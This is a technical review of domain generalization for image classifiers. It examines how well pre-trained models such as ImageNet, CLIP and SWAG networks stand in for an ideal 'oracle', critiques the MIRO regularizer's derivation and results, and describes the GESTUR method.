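# Pre-trained models as approximations of an oracle model under distribution shift

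## Domain generalization and the idea of an oracle model

Domain generalization is the branch of machine learning concerned with models that must work on data from sources absent from their training. In a standard example from pathology, a developer trains a classifier to detect tumour tissue, using pathologist-labelled microscope slides from a few hospitals, and wants to use it at a hospital that contributed no slides. Accuracy is often much lower there. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets, including one of tissue slides from five hospitals, in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that arise in practice. On all ten, models trained with standard methods performed substantially worse on these test data than on data like the training set.

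Much of the difference between hospitals' images comes from how each hospital produces them. *A Survey on Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (Niu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) lists the device manufacturer and the scanning protocol among the causes. Labelled data from every hospital would largely remove the problem, but privacy concerns, limits on data sharing and the cost of expert annotation make collecting it infeasible.

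A domain, in this literature, is a body of data collected from one source or in one style, such as one hospital's slides, or photographs, or sketches. Koh and colleagues treat each domain as a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. Source domains supply the labelled training data, and the target domain supplies the test. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. In domain generalization the target is never one of the sources, and the developer sees nothing from it beforehand, not even unlabelled images. (With unlabelled target images the problem becomes domain adaptation, which has its own methods.)

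The image classifiers at issue have two parts. A feature extractor f turns an image x into a vector of numbers, its features, and a classifier g turns the features into a label, so the whole model is h(x) = g(f(x)). The plainest way to train it is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given n labelled examples from the source domains, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM looks for the model with the smallest average loss:

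(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The ERM formula does not refer to domains. ERM assumes that test examples follow the same distribution as training examples, which is not true in domain generalization. Specialised methods therefore extend ERM. CORAL, for example, pushes the features towards the same mean and covariance in every source domain, in the hope that what the source domains share will also hold in the target domain.

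### DomainBed and the strength of plain training

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty such algorithms, but they were hard to compare because papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test bed, DomainBed, and ran fourteen algorithms on it, including ERM. They trained each algorithm on all but one domain of a dataset and measured its accuracy on the domain left out. They repeated this for every domain and averaged the results.

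Choosing settings such as the learning rate is awkward in domain generalization. Developers normally pick the settings that do best on held-back data resembling the test data, but here no such data exist. The usual DomainBed rule relies on source data alone. It splits each domain 80/20, trains on the larger parts of the source domains, and keeps the settings that score best on the smaller parts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried twenty random combinations of settings for each algorithm and hidden domain, and ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

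Two of the seven datasets are artificial variants of handwritten digits. The other five appear throughout later work. The last column gives the accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM on hidden domains, with settings chosen using source data.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | 85.5% |
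| VLCS | photographs from four older datasets | 5 | 10,729 | 77.5% |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product images, real-world images | 65 | 15,588 | 66.5% |
| TerraIncognita | wild animals, from camera traps at four locations | 10 | 24,788 | 46.1% |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real-world images, sketches | 345 | 586,575 | 40.9% |

"Domain" means different things across these benchmarks. In PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, the domains differ in image style. VLCS and TerraIncognita contain only photographs, and their domains differ by who collected the images in VLCS and by camera location in TerraIncognita.

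Over all seven datasets, ERM averaged 66.6%. Of the thirteen other algorithms, the best, CORAL, averaged 67.5%, and the worst averaged 63.3%. No gain over ERM was statistically significant. The paper's main claim, that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, slightly understates the differences. Nearly all the methods score alike on the digit datasets, which narrows the gaps between their averages. Over the other five datasets, CORAL led by about 1.3 points. Under another selection rule in the paper, leaving out one source domain at a time, it led by 1.8 points across all seven. These margins are still small for a decade of work on finding what source domains have in common.

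Switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, helped more, improving ERM by 3.7 points on the five datasets. Both networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hypothesized that, among such networks, accuracy on a new domain depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet. *ERM++* (2023) kept ERM but improved the training routine, including how it uses the training data and selects the final parameters. It improved on standard ERM by over 5% across five datasets and beat the best specialised methods of the time. Since plain training from a good starting point could compete with specialised methods, the starting point itself was worth studying.

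The benchmark's makers acknowledged that someone who needed to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few, and that medical imaging across hospitals would be a more realistic test. Koh and colleagues likewise consider cartoon-to-photograph splits useful for controlled study but unlike the shifts that arise in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also asked why anyone should expect a network to classify cartoons after training only on photographs. Part of the answer is that the network may also have been trained on data from outside the source domains.

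### Three pre-trained models and their data

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline as having three stages. Developers pre-train a model on a large general dataset, fine-tune it by training it further on task data from the source domains, and test it on the target domain. Plain fine-tuning is ERM that starts from the pre-trained weights and adds nothing to keep the model near them. An "unseen" target domain is unseen only during fine-tuning, since the pre-training data may contain any number of similar images.

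*Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared three pre-trained models that come up often. The one trained on the least data is an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the default in DomainBed. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, labeled by people. Cha and colleagues presume that it contains hardly any paintings or sketches.

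OpenAI's CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from the vocabulary of English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each training step adjusts both networks on a batch of 32,768 pairs so that an image's features are close to those of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch.

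A model trained this way can classify images without any examples of the task, which is called zero-shot use. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose text is closest to the image. Zero-shot CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train that network.

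SWAG, from Meta, has the largest dataset. In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 3.6 billion public Instagram images to predict which of roughly 27,000 hashtags the person posting had attached. These labels are plentiful but noisy, because some hashtags, such as #repost, don't describe what is in the image. Cha and colleagues used a SWAG RegNetY-16GF network. The dataset is not public, so outside researchers cannot check whether it includes images from a given target domain.

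More pre-training data did not reliably improve results after plain fine-tuning. In experiments by Cha and colleagues, average accuracy on hidden domains across the five DomainBed datasets was 64.2% with the ImageNet model, 61.1% with CLIP and 68.0% with SWAG. CLIP scored lower than the ImageNet model despite having seen around 300 times as many images. The networks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Cha and colleagues attribute the poor results to fine-tuning, because training on a few source domains can damage general features that the model already had.

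### The oracle and its substitutes

Fine-tuning can spoil a good model, and one remedy is to keep the model close to a reference during training. Cha and colleagues start from an ideal reference, the oracle model, which generalizes to any possible domain, including domains that nobody has collected yet. A developer who had one could run it on the source images and train the new model to keep its features informative about the oracle's. The new model would then be less likely to rely on quirks of the source domains, such as the stain one hospital uses, because a feature extractor that works in every domain would depend little on them.

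Cha and colleagues describe an oracle model as "not achievable in practice". Their method, MIRO, instead trains a model to stay close to a pre-trained one, which serves as an approximation of the oracle. How much MIRO can achieve depends on how good that approximation is.

How closely a pre-trained model approximates an oracle is hard to measure, because there is no oracle to compare it with. As a substitute, Cha and colleagues trained a single model on labeled data from all four PACS domains. This model averaged 97.2% on validation data when built on ResNet-50 and 98.4% when built on RegNetY-16GF. They then estimated the mutual information between its features and those of various candidate models, which is a measure of how much can be learned about one set of features from the other.

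The paper also calls the all-domain model an oracle, which can be confusing. This model is excellent at classifying seven kinds of object in four styles of picture, but nobody has shown that it would work on infographics or images of lymph nodes. A pre-trained model that is close to it has features that suit PACS. The claim that the same pre-trained model is close to one that works on every domain is much larger, and a measurement on PACS cannot support it.

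Other papers use "oracle" to mean something other than the ideal model that works in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use "oracle" selection to mean choosing settings using data from the test domain. This raises ERM's score by about two points, but they do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark. Teterwak and colleagues use "oracle" for a model trained on the target domain.

The assumption to test is that a given pre-trained model is close enough to the oracle on a given target domain for staying near the pre-trained model to help. Cha and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that a model pre-trained on large and diverse datasets should contain information about diverse domains. Their argument combines two claims, that the pre-training data include images like those of the target domain and that the model learned from those images the features the task needs.

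Both claims depend on the model and the domain, so the same model can approximate the oracle well for one target and poorly for another. The older methods assume that something stays constant between source and target, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call every such assumption untestable. Coverage, by contrast, can be checked where the pre-training data are open, because researchers can search them for sketches or tissue slides. Learning is harder to establish because it requires measuring the model itself.

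ImageNet probably does not cover the sketches in PACS, if Cha and colleagues are right that it contains few drawings. Medical images are a more extreme case. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was quite weak at detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue, and noted that CLIP, like almost all humans, may have had no prior experience with the task. We cannot tell from the low score alone whether such images were missing from CLIP's 400 million training examples or were present with captions that taught it nothing useful.

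A model may also fail to learn adequately what its pre-training data covers. Teterwak and colleagues found that having visually similar images in the pre-training data predicts accuracy on a target domain only weakly, and they argue that how well the model learned those images matters more. For example, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten large models intended for pathology images, so the general subject matter should not have been a difficulty. The features of all ten strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from, and could be used to predict the centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these features made mistakes, the cause tended to be images of another class from the same centre. A later evaluation of twenty such models by Kömen and colleagues, summarized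 in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found none fully robust to a change of centre, although models with more training data tended to do better.

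## MIRO: training a model to stay close to a pre-trained one

MIRO (Mutual Information Regularization with Oracle) trains a new model on the labelled source images as usual, but adds one term that penalizes the model when its features drift from those of a frozen copy of the pre-trained model. Cha and colleagues derive this term from the oracle model, and their derivation is the only formal link between the oracle and the pre-trained model used in its place.

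### From the oracle to a bound

Write f* for the oracle's feature extractor, f⁰ for the pre-trained one and f for the one in training. For an image x, their features are Z* = f*(x), Z⁰ = f⁰(x) and Z = f(x). With access to f*, a developer would solve the following problem:

maximize I(Z*; Z) subject to L(h) − L(h̄) ≤ ε

Here I is mutual information, L is the loss on the source domains, h̄ is the model that ERM alone would find, and ε is a small tolerance. Many models fit the source data about as well as h̄ does, some of them by relying on quirks of those domains. Among these, the developer wants the model whose features share the most information with the oracle's. The loss is limited because features can share a lot of information with the oracle's even when the classifier on top of them is useless.

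Mutual information is the uncertainty about Z* at the outset minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. Calculating what remains requires the true distribution of Z* given Z, which nobody has. The usual way around this is to guess. One picks a convenient distribution q(Z* | Z) and scores it by the log-probability it gives to the oracle's actual features, averaged over images. No guess can score better on average than the true distribution, which gives a lower bound:

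I(Z*; Z) ≥ E[log q(Z* | Z)] + H(Z*)

E is the average, and H(Z*) is the entropy of the oracle's features, or the initial uncertainty about them. The two sides are equal when q is exactly right. Since H(Z*) does not depend on the new model, a developer can raise the bound just by improving the score.

The average covers only source images because the developer has no others, and no term in the bound refers to the target domain. Cha and colleagues expect a model with features like the oracle's on source images to do well on other domains too. This is plausible, but they acknowledge in their appendix that no theoretical guarantee connects mutual information with the oracle to accuracy on unseen domains.

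### Putting the pre-trained model in the oracle's place

The score still contains Z*, so Cha and colleagues replace it with Z⁰. Moving the point at which one evaluates a smooth function changes the value by at most the distance moved times the steepest slope along the way. Applied to log q, this gives:

I(Z*; Z) ≥ E[log q(Z⁰ | Z)] − C · d(f*, f⁰) + H(Z*)

The distance d(f*, f⁰) is the largest value of ‖f*(x) − f⁰(x)‖ over all inputs x, and C limits the average slope of log q. MIRO maximizes the first term, which a developer can compute, and drops the distance term because training the new model changes neither f* nor f⁰.

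Dropping the distance term is valid for optimization, because removing a constant does not move the maximum. But that term was the only part of the bound that depended on how well the pre-trained model approximates the oracle. Without it, training is identical whether d is 0.1 or 1,000. If d is small, training raises a meaningful lower bound on the mutual information with the oracle, but if d is huge, the bound is far below zero, and raising it guarantees nothing because mutual information is never negative anyway. The developer cannot tell which case applies from the training loss or anything else in the procedure. Cha and colleagues call the inequality "tight enough" and note that equality holds when d is zero, meaning that the pre-trained model is already the oracle.

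The problem is worse because d is the largest distance over all inputs. A pre-trained model might agree with the oracle on photographs, paintings and sketches but disagree strongly on radar images, and the radar images alone would make d large, even if nobody intends to use the model on them. An earlier line of the proof uses only the distances on the images being averaged, and the next line replaces them with the worst case. So a large d does not show that the pre-trained model approximates the oracle poorly on the target domain, although a small d would show that it approximates the oracle well everywhere.

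The distance also depends on how a model encodes its features. If we reverse the sign of every feature in f*, the new features carry the same information, and a classifier with its own signs reversed makes the same predictions. Mutual information does not change under this or any other invertible re-coding, but the distance from f⁰ can go from nearly zero to twice the length of the feature vector. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of this problem in its theory by measuring the distance between two feature extractors after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. MIRO's bound has a similar charitable reading. Any re-coded oracle is still an oracle, so we can take f* to be the version nearest to f⁰. The remaining distance is then closer to what the pre-trained model lacks.

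A subtler problem is that Cha and colleagues treat C as a constant. For the Gaussian q that MIRO uses, the slope of log q is the gap between a feature and its predicted value, divided by the variance. MIRO learns this variance, which shrinks as the new model copies the pre-trained one more exactly. Suppose that on one feature the new model is 0.2 away from the pre-trained model, the variance is 0.04, and the oracle's value is a further 1.0 away in the same direction. The squared gap divided by the variance is then 1 for the pre-trained feature and 36 for the oracle's. Close copying therefore makes the bound more sensitive to errors in the pre-trained model's approximation of the oracle. The paper's regularity condition ensures that the average squared slope is finite for a given model, which is weaker than a single limit that holds throughout training.

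### The loss in practice

To turn the bound into a loss, Cha and colleagues replace the limit on the source loss with a weighted sum and let q be a Gaussian with mean μ(Z) and covariance matrix V(Z):

L(h) + λ · E[ log|V(Z)| + (Z⁰ − μ(Z))ᵀ V(Z)⁻¹ (Z⁰ − μ(Z)) ]

The mean μ(Z) predicts the pre-trained model's features from the new model's, and V(Z) measures how uncertain the prediction is. The weight λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

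In principle, μ could be a small network that translates between two codings, so that the new model could re-code its features without being penalized. In the version that Cha and colleagues used, μ returns Z, and V has one learned variance per feature, the same for every image. They tried more complicated versions, which took more computation and were no more accurate. The simple version computes a squared distance between two sets of features, with learned weights, so it penalizes a harmless re-coding as if it were a loss of information.

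Training starts with two copies of the pre-trained model, one frozen and one free to change. Each batch of source images passes through both. The optimizer updates the free copy, its classifier and the variances to reduce the loss. MIRO compares the two copies at five depths of the network, not only at its final output, because features near the output tend to be specific to the pre-training task, such as telling apart ImageNet's classes.

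The learned variances change how the penalty behaves. For one feature with a gap e between the two models and a variance s, the penalty is:

log s + e²/s

The pull towards the pre-trained feature weakens as the gap e grows, because s adapts to the gap. Setting the penalty's derivative with respect to s, which is 1/s − e²/s², to zero gives s = e², or the mean squared gap when the gap varies between images. Substituting s = e² into the penalty gives 2 log e + 1, whose slope is 2/e. This slope is 10 at a gap of 0.2 and 1 at a gap of 2. If s were fixed, the slope with respect to e would be 2e/s, so the pull would grow with the gap.

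(The weakening applies to a feature as a whole. Since all images share the variance, an image with an unusually large gap on some feature still feels a stronger pull than the other images do.)

MIRO therefore constrains a feature strongly if training on the task changes it little, and weakly if training changes it a lot. This seems to happen in practice, since the learned variances were larger in layers closer to the output on every dataset. Relaxing the constraint this way is a sensible way to leave room for learning, but it does not compensate for the missing distance term. The variance grows both when a feature moves because the pre-trained version was wrong for the task and when it moves because that helps the model exploit one hospital's staining habits.

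### Comparing features with an all-domain model

Cha and colleagues looked for evidence that pre-trained models are close to an oracle by comparing several networks with models trained on all four PACS domains. They estimated the mutual information between two models by training a small network to tell whether two feature vectors, one from each model, came from the same image. The easier it is to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, the higher the estimate.

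For both architectures, the untouched pre-trained network shared more information with the all-domain model than a network with random weights did. The SWAG network scored higher than the ImageNet one. Plain fine-tuning substantially reduced the SWAG network's score. MIRO's models had the highest scores of all, and the order of the trained models matched their accuracy on hidden domains:

| Training on PACS | ResNet-50, ImageNet | RegNetY-16GF, SWAG |
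|---|---|---|
| ERM from random weights | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| ERM from pre-trained weights | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| MIRO | 85.4% | 97.4% |

How much this supports the assumption depends on where the all-domain models came from. Cha and colleagues do not state which weights they started with. PACS has fewer than 10,000 images, too few for a ResNet-50 with random weights to reach the all-domain model's 97% easily, so the all-domain models very probably started from the same pre-trained weights as the networks under test. (The 51.6% in the table is no proof of this, since it measures accuracy on a domain the network had not seen.)

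An all-domain model that started from the ImageNet network would keep many of that network's features, including some irrelevant to PACS, and all of them would count towards mutual information. MIRO would then score well partly because it stays close to the same starting network. Starting the all-domain model from different pre-trained weights would have been a cleaner test. The ImageNet and SWAG scores are also hard to compare, because each network was measured against an all-domain model of its own architecture.

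This objection is weaker against the drop after plain fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned SWAG network started from the same pre-trained model as MIRO's and still lost information that the all-domain model had.

### Accuracy on DomainBed

On the five DomainBed datasets, MIRO improved average accuracy on hidden domains with every pre-trained model that Cha and colleagues tried. In the table below, Barlow Twins and MoCo v3 are methods for learning from ImageNet images without using their labels, and ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

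| Pre-trained model | ERM | MIRO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels, ResNet-50 | 64.2% | 65.9% | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, Barlow Twins, ResNet-50 | 58.4% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| ImageNet, MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 65.0% | 1.3 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 61.2% | 16.3 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 61.1% | 73.7% | 12.6 |
| SWAG, RegNetY-16GF | 68.0% | 74.1% | 6.1 |

With the standard ImageNet network, MIRO averaged 65.9%, ahead of every specialised method in the comparison, the best of which averaged 65.1%. It also beat six older techniques for using a pre-trained model during training. These averaged between 62.5% and 64.5%, and only one did better than ERM. So with an ImageNet model, whether staying close to the starting point helps depends on how a method does it.

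The much larger gains for CLIP and SWAG fit the idea that models with more pre-training data are closer to the oracle, but the ResNet-50 results fit it less well. With that architecture, MIRO reached 61.2% from CLIP and 65.9% from ImageNet, even though CLIP's dataset is far larger. CLIP did better only with the vision transformer. The gains also depend on how low the ERM scores are, and 44.9% is remarkably low.

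SWAD, which averages a model's weights over many steps of training, recovered most of the SWAG gain without reference to an oracle. Starting from the SWAG network, ERM with SWAD reached 73.2%, against MIRO's 74.1%. Using MIRO and SWAD together gave 77.3%, so their effects do not entirely overlap. Both may still work partly by keeping a model close to its starting point. *ERM++*, the study that improved ERM's training routine, describes weight averaging as pulling a model back towards its starting point, because the average includes weights from early in training.

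### Why plain fine-tuning harms large models

MIRO limits a well-documented side effect of fine-tuning, which can make a pre-trained model worse at recognizing the same kinds of object in unfamiliar pictures. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five variants of ImageNet with renditions, sketches, odd viewpoints and other changes. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on the five variants fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

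Kumar and colleagues explain how this can happen by comparing fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, with linear probing, which freezes the feature extractor and trains only a linear classifier on top. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the training images. Meanwhile, the classifier adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the features along other directions, which stay as they were.

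A two-input example shows the effect. Let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂, and let the pre-trained model have a single, perfect feature, also x₁ + x₂. The classifier multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at 0. In all the training examples, x₂ is zero. Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the model correct on every input. Fine-tuning changes both v and the weight b that the feature gives to x₁. It stops when v × b = 1, which makes the training examples correct. With very small steps, this happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ 1.27. The feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero in training, so for the input (0, 1) the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1. Fine-tuning has introduced an error on inputs unlike the training data, even though the training loss is zero.

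Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. When the features are good and the test data include directions missing from the training data, fine-tuning's error on shifted data stays above a fixed level throughout training, so stopping early does not remove it. Linear probing with perfect features has no such error. Real networks are not linear, but experiments on ten distribution shifts showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on data like the training set and 59.3% on shifted data, compared with 82.9% and 66.2% for linear probing. The largest difference was on DomainNet, where models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings reached 55.5% with fine-tuning and 79.7% with linear probing.

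The example with two inputs suggests finding a good v before changing anything else. Kumar and colleagues trained the linear classifier first and then fine-tuned the whole network. This gave 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone.

Wortsman and colleagues repaired the damage after training by averaging each original weight with its fine-tuned counterpart. The averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the variants. Penalizing the distance between the two sets of weights during fine-tuning did not match these results.

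This explains why staying near a good pre-trained model helps, but the theorem assumes that the model is good. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this assumption may hold when pre-training has covered both the training and test distributions. In their experiments, fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the pre-trained model was older and weaker, and also when the shift was tiny. Their two-stage method is one of six older techniques that MIRO beat on DomainBed. Starting from the ImageNet network, the two-stage method scored 63.3% there, slightly below plain ERM. This may be because ImageNet features are less useful to preserve when the test images are cartoons or quick drawings, though other differences between the experiments could explain it.

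Feature distortion also depends heavily on the learning rate, the size of each training step. Wortsman and colleagues found that reducing it tenfold changed accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on its variants. A developer who picks the learning rate using data like the training set would see little difference between the two rates.

In MIRO's most impressive result, most of the apparent benefit of consulting the stand-in was available from using a smaller learning rate. In their CLIP and SWAG experiments, Cha and colleagues tuned only λ and kept the learning rate at 0.00005. With a CLIP vision transformer, they measured 61.1% for ERM and 73.7% for MIRO, a gain of 12.6 points. *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) reports 72.2% for ERM with a CLIP vision transformer on the same five datasets, in a set-up with a learning rate ten times smaller, which reduces MIRO's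 gain to 1.5 points. The comparison is not quite fair to MIRO, whose score might also improve with a smaller learning rate.

MIRO also adds less to a stronger baseline when the network is pre-trained on ImageNet. *ERM++* reached 68.9% with a ResNet-50, and adding MIRO raised this to 69.4%. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.4% on the camera-trap images of TerraIncognita but fell from 89.8% to 88.8% on PACS. *ERM++* shares part of the reasoning behind MIRO. It points out that pre-training data can resemble the target domain more than the source data do, for instance when a model pre-trained on photographs learns a task from sketches and then has to classify photographs again. Several parts of its training routine, including a first stage that trains only the classifier, are meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned in pre-training.

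### How strong the pull should be

The most direct evidence about the assumption in Cha and colleagues' work comes from varying λ. A stronger pull towards the stand-in should help if the stand-in is informative about the target domain; otherwise it should hurt, because it interferes with learning the task.

On PACS, accuracy on hidden domains rose markedly at larger values of λ when the pre-trained model was CLIP or SWAG. With the ImageNet network, larger values tended to lower accuracy, most clearly when the hidden domain was cartoons or sketches. Cha and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet containing almost no such pictures. The trends were similar on OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, where the ImageNet network lost accuracy at high λ in some of the hidden domains.

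The falling curves for ImageNet are more convincing than the rising curves for CLIP. The curves show the difference from ERM, and for CLIP the ERM score was low partly because of the learning rate. Almost anything that restrained training would have helped, so the rising curves do not establish that CLIP is close to an oracle. That explanation does not apply to ImageNet, where the same penalty, with the same derivation, made a model worse at the kinds of picture its pre-trained stand-in for the oracle had hardly seen.

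The sweep also illustrates the practical drawback of dropping the distance term. Cha and colleagues could plot these curves because they had labels for the hidden domains, but a developer has to choose λ using source data, without knowing how the stand-in performs on the target.

PACS was the only dataset on which MIRO with the ImageNet network did not lead the other methods. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance (2023)* attributes this to the penalty, arguing that keeping features close to the pre-trained ones can be harmful under a large distribution shift. This is an interpretation, not an experimental result, but it agrees with the sweep and with MIRO's 97.4% on PACS with SWAG. The SWAG result indicates that MIRO can work well on PACS.

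*Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* provides similar evidence with a different penalty. It uses CLIP's text network to classify images by type, such as photo or sketch, and penalizes the new model when its classifications differ from the frozen model's. A test on PACS motivated this penalty. CLIP identified which of four styles an image had 82.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 26.7% afterwards, which is close to chance. The method reached 78.5% on DomainBed. On the five ImageNet variants, it improved on Kumar and colleagues' two-stage method by 2.9 points when the frozen model was CLIP. The improvement was 0.3 points with two similar models that were trained on only about 15 million images and were much less accurate to begin with.

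Further experiments tested the pre-trained model as a stand-in for the oracle in harder settings. Cha and colleagues tried MIRO on lymph-node slides, where it gained less than a point over ERM. Teterwak and colleagues later included MIRO in experiments that separate well-covered from poorly covered images.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The idea that pre-trained models already generalize has since become a common starting point. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, reports that older methods tried to extract general features from the source domain. Newer ones rely on the pre-trained model for general knowledge and use the source data mainly to adapt it to the task.

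Some recent work adopts MIRO's assumption with little change. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) studies training sets with some wrong labels, and adds MIRO's loss to methods designed for such errors. This is reasonable because the penalty compares features and does not use labels. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) combines the pre-trained model with a method that relates images of the same class to one another.

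Other methods use a different reference. *PEER pressure* (2025) addresses training on a single source domain, where developers often alter the images to imitate other domains, which can distort features. It replaces the original pre-trained network with a frozen model of the task and maximizes mutual information between that model and the one in training. This reference has the advantage of being trained on the task, but it has learned from only the one source domain, so it may be no closer to an oracle. *SHED* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image network and freezes its text network, so the embeddings of class names serve as fixed reference points while the image features can change.

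*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) adds a penalty that confines the changes made by fine-tuning to combinations of components found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that breaks a model's features down into many components, of which only a few are active for any one image, and which people can often interpret. The method assumes less than MIRO does, because the pre-trained model need not give the right features for the target domain as long as it contains the components needed to build them. For images unlike anything in the pre-training data, even those components could be missing.

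A theorem in *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) includes the quantity that MIRO leaves out. The paper is not about image classification but about making large numbers of decisions with little data for each. The theorem bounds the error due to imperfect pre-training, and the bound shrinks as the pre-training distribution gets closer to the target distribution. The pre-trained estimator is "oracle-optimal" and needs no fine-tuning when the two distributions are the same, but otherwise good performance has to come from task data. The theorem applies to a particular kind of statistical problem and does not transfer to CLIP or ImageNet models. However, it uses the distance between two data distributions, which is easier to investigate than the distance to an oracle model, since nobody can build one.

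*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies Wortsman and colleagues' method to language models that solve mathematics problems, averaging later weights with earlier ones to recover the variety in their solutions that fine-tuning had reduced.

*PriFT* (2026) uses the pre-trained model to weight each token in the training text, giving less weight to tokens that the pre-trained model considers unlikely. It also tests weights from a stronger model, and concludes that a model's own pre-trained version can remain the most reliable reference because its distribution best matches that of the model being fine-tuned. If the reference were useful because it approximates an ideal model, the stronger model should have been the better choice.

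## GESTUR: a loose approximation that keeps learning the task

MIRO compares the new model with the same frozen pre-trained network throughout training, so the reference never gains the task knowledge it lacks. In *Gradient Estimation for Unseen Domain Risk Minimization with Pre-Trained Models*, Lew, Son and Chang (2023) proposed GESTUR, whose reference learns the task during training. They assume only that a pre-trained model loosely approximates the oracle on unseen domains. The pre-trained model lacks task knowledge because it was trained for a different objective, such as matching captions to pictures, and learning the task should bring it closer to the oracle.

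Zero-shot CLIP scored 96.8% on PACS and 83.0% on OfficeHome, but 31.3% on the camera-trap animals of TerraIncognita, where a fine-tuned CLIP did better. *Learn to Preserve and Diversify* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures, taken largely from the GESTUR paper. A frozen zero-shot CLIP would therefore be an excellent reference for PACS and a poor one for TerraIncognita.

Under the new assumption, GESTUR can start from a worse reference than MIRO, but training on source labels must then move that reference towards the oracle. Plain fine-tuning often moves a model away from the oracle, so GESTUR updates the reference slowly.

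### Two experts and an estimated gradient

GESTUR keeps two copies of the feature extractor, both starting from the pre-trained weights. One, the task expert, trains on the source domains. The other, the generalization expert, never sees a gradient. After each step it moves a thousandth of the way towards the task expert:

θ_G ← m θ_G + (1 − m) θ_T, with m = 0.999

Here θ_T and θ_G are the weights of the two experts. Training lasts 5,000 steps, or 15,000 on DomainNet, and the developer keeps only the generalization expert.

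Ideally, the task expert would also follow the gradient of the loss on the unseen domain, but nobody can compute that without data from the domain. GESTUR estimates this gradient from θ_G − θ_T, the direction from the task expert to the generalization expert. If the generalization expert is better on unseen domains, a small move towards it should reduce the loss there.

The printed algorithm has a sign problem. The loss should fall as the task expert moves towards the generalization expert, so the direction of that move, θ_G − θ_T, estimates the negative of the gradient. The algorithm adds θ_G − θ_T to the source gradient, and gradient descent then subtracts the sum, which pushes the task expert away from the generalization expert.

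Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, set out the corresponding calculation for a pull towards fixed weights θ₀. The gradient of ½‖θ − θ₀‖² is θ − θ₀, the current weights minus the reference, and adding this to the loss gradient makes descent move towards θ₀. With plain gradient descent, GESTUR's update should therefore be:

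θ_T ← θ_T − η [ g + λ(θ_T − θ_G) ]

where g is the gradient on the source domains, η is the learning rate and λ is the scale of the pull.

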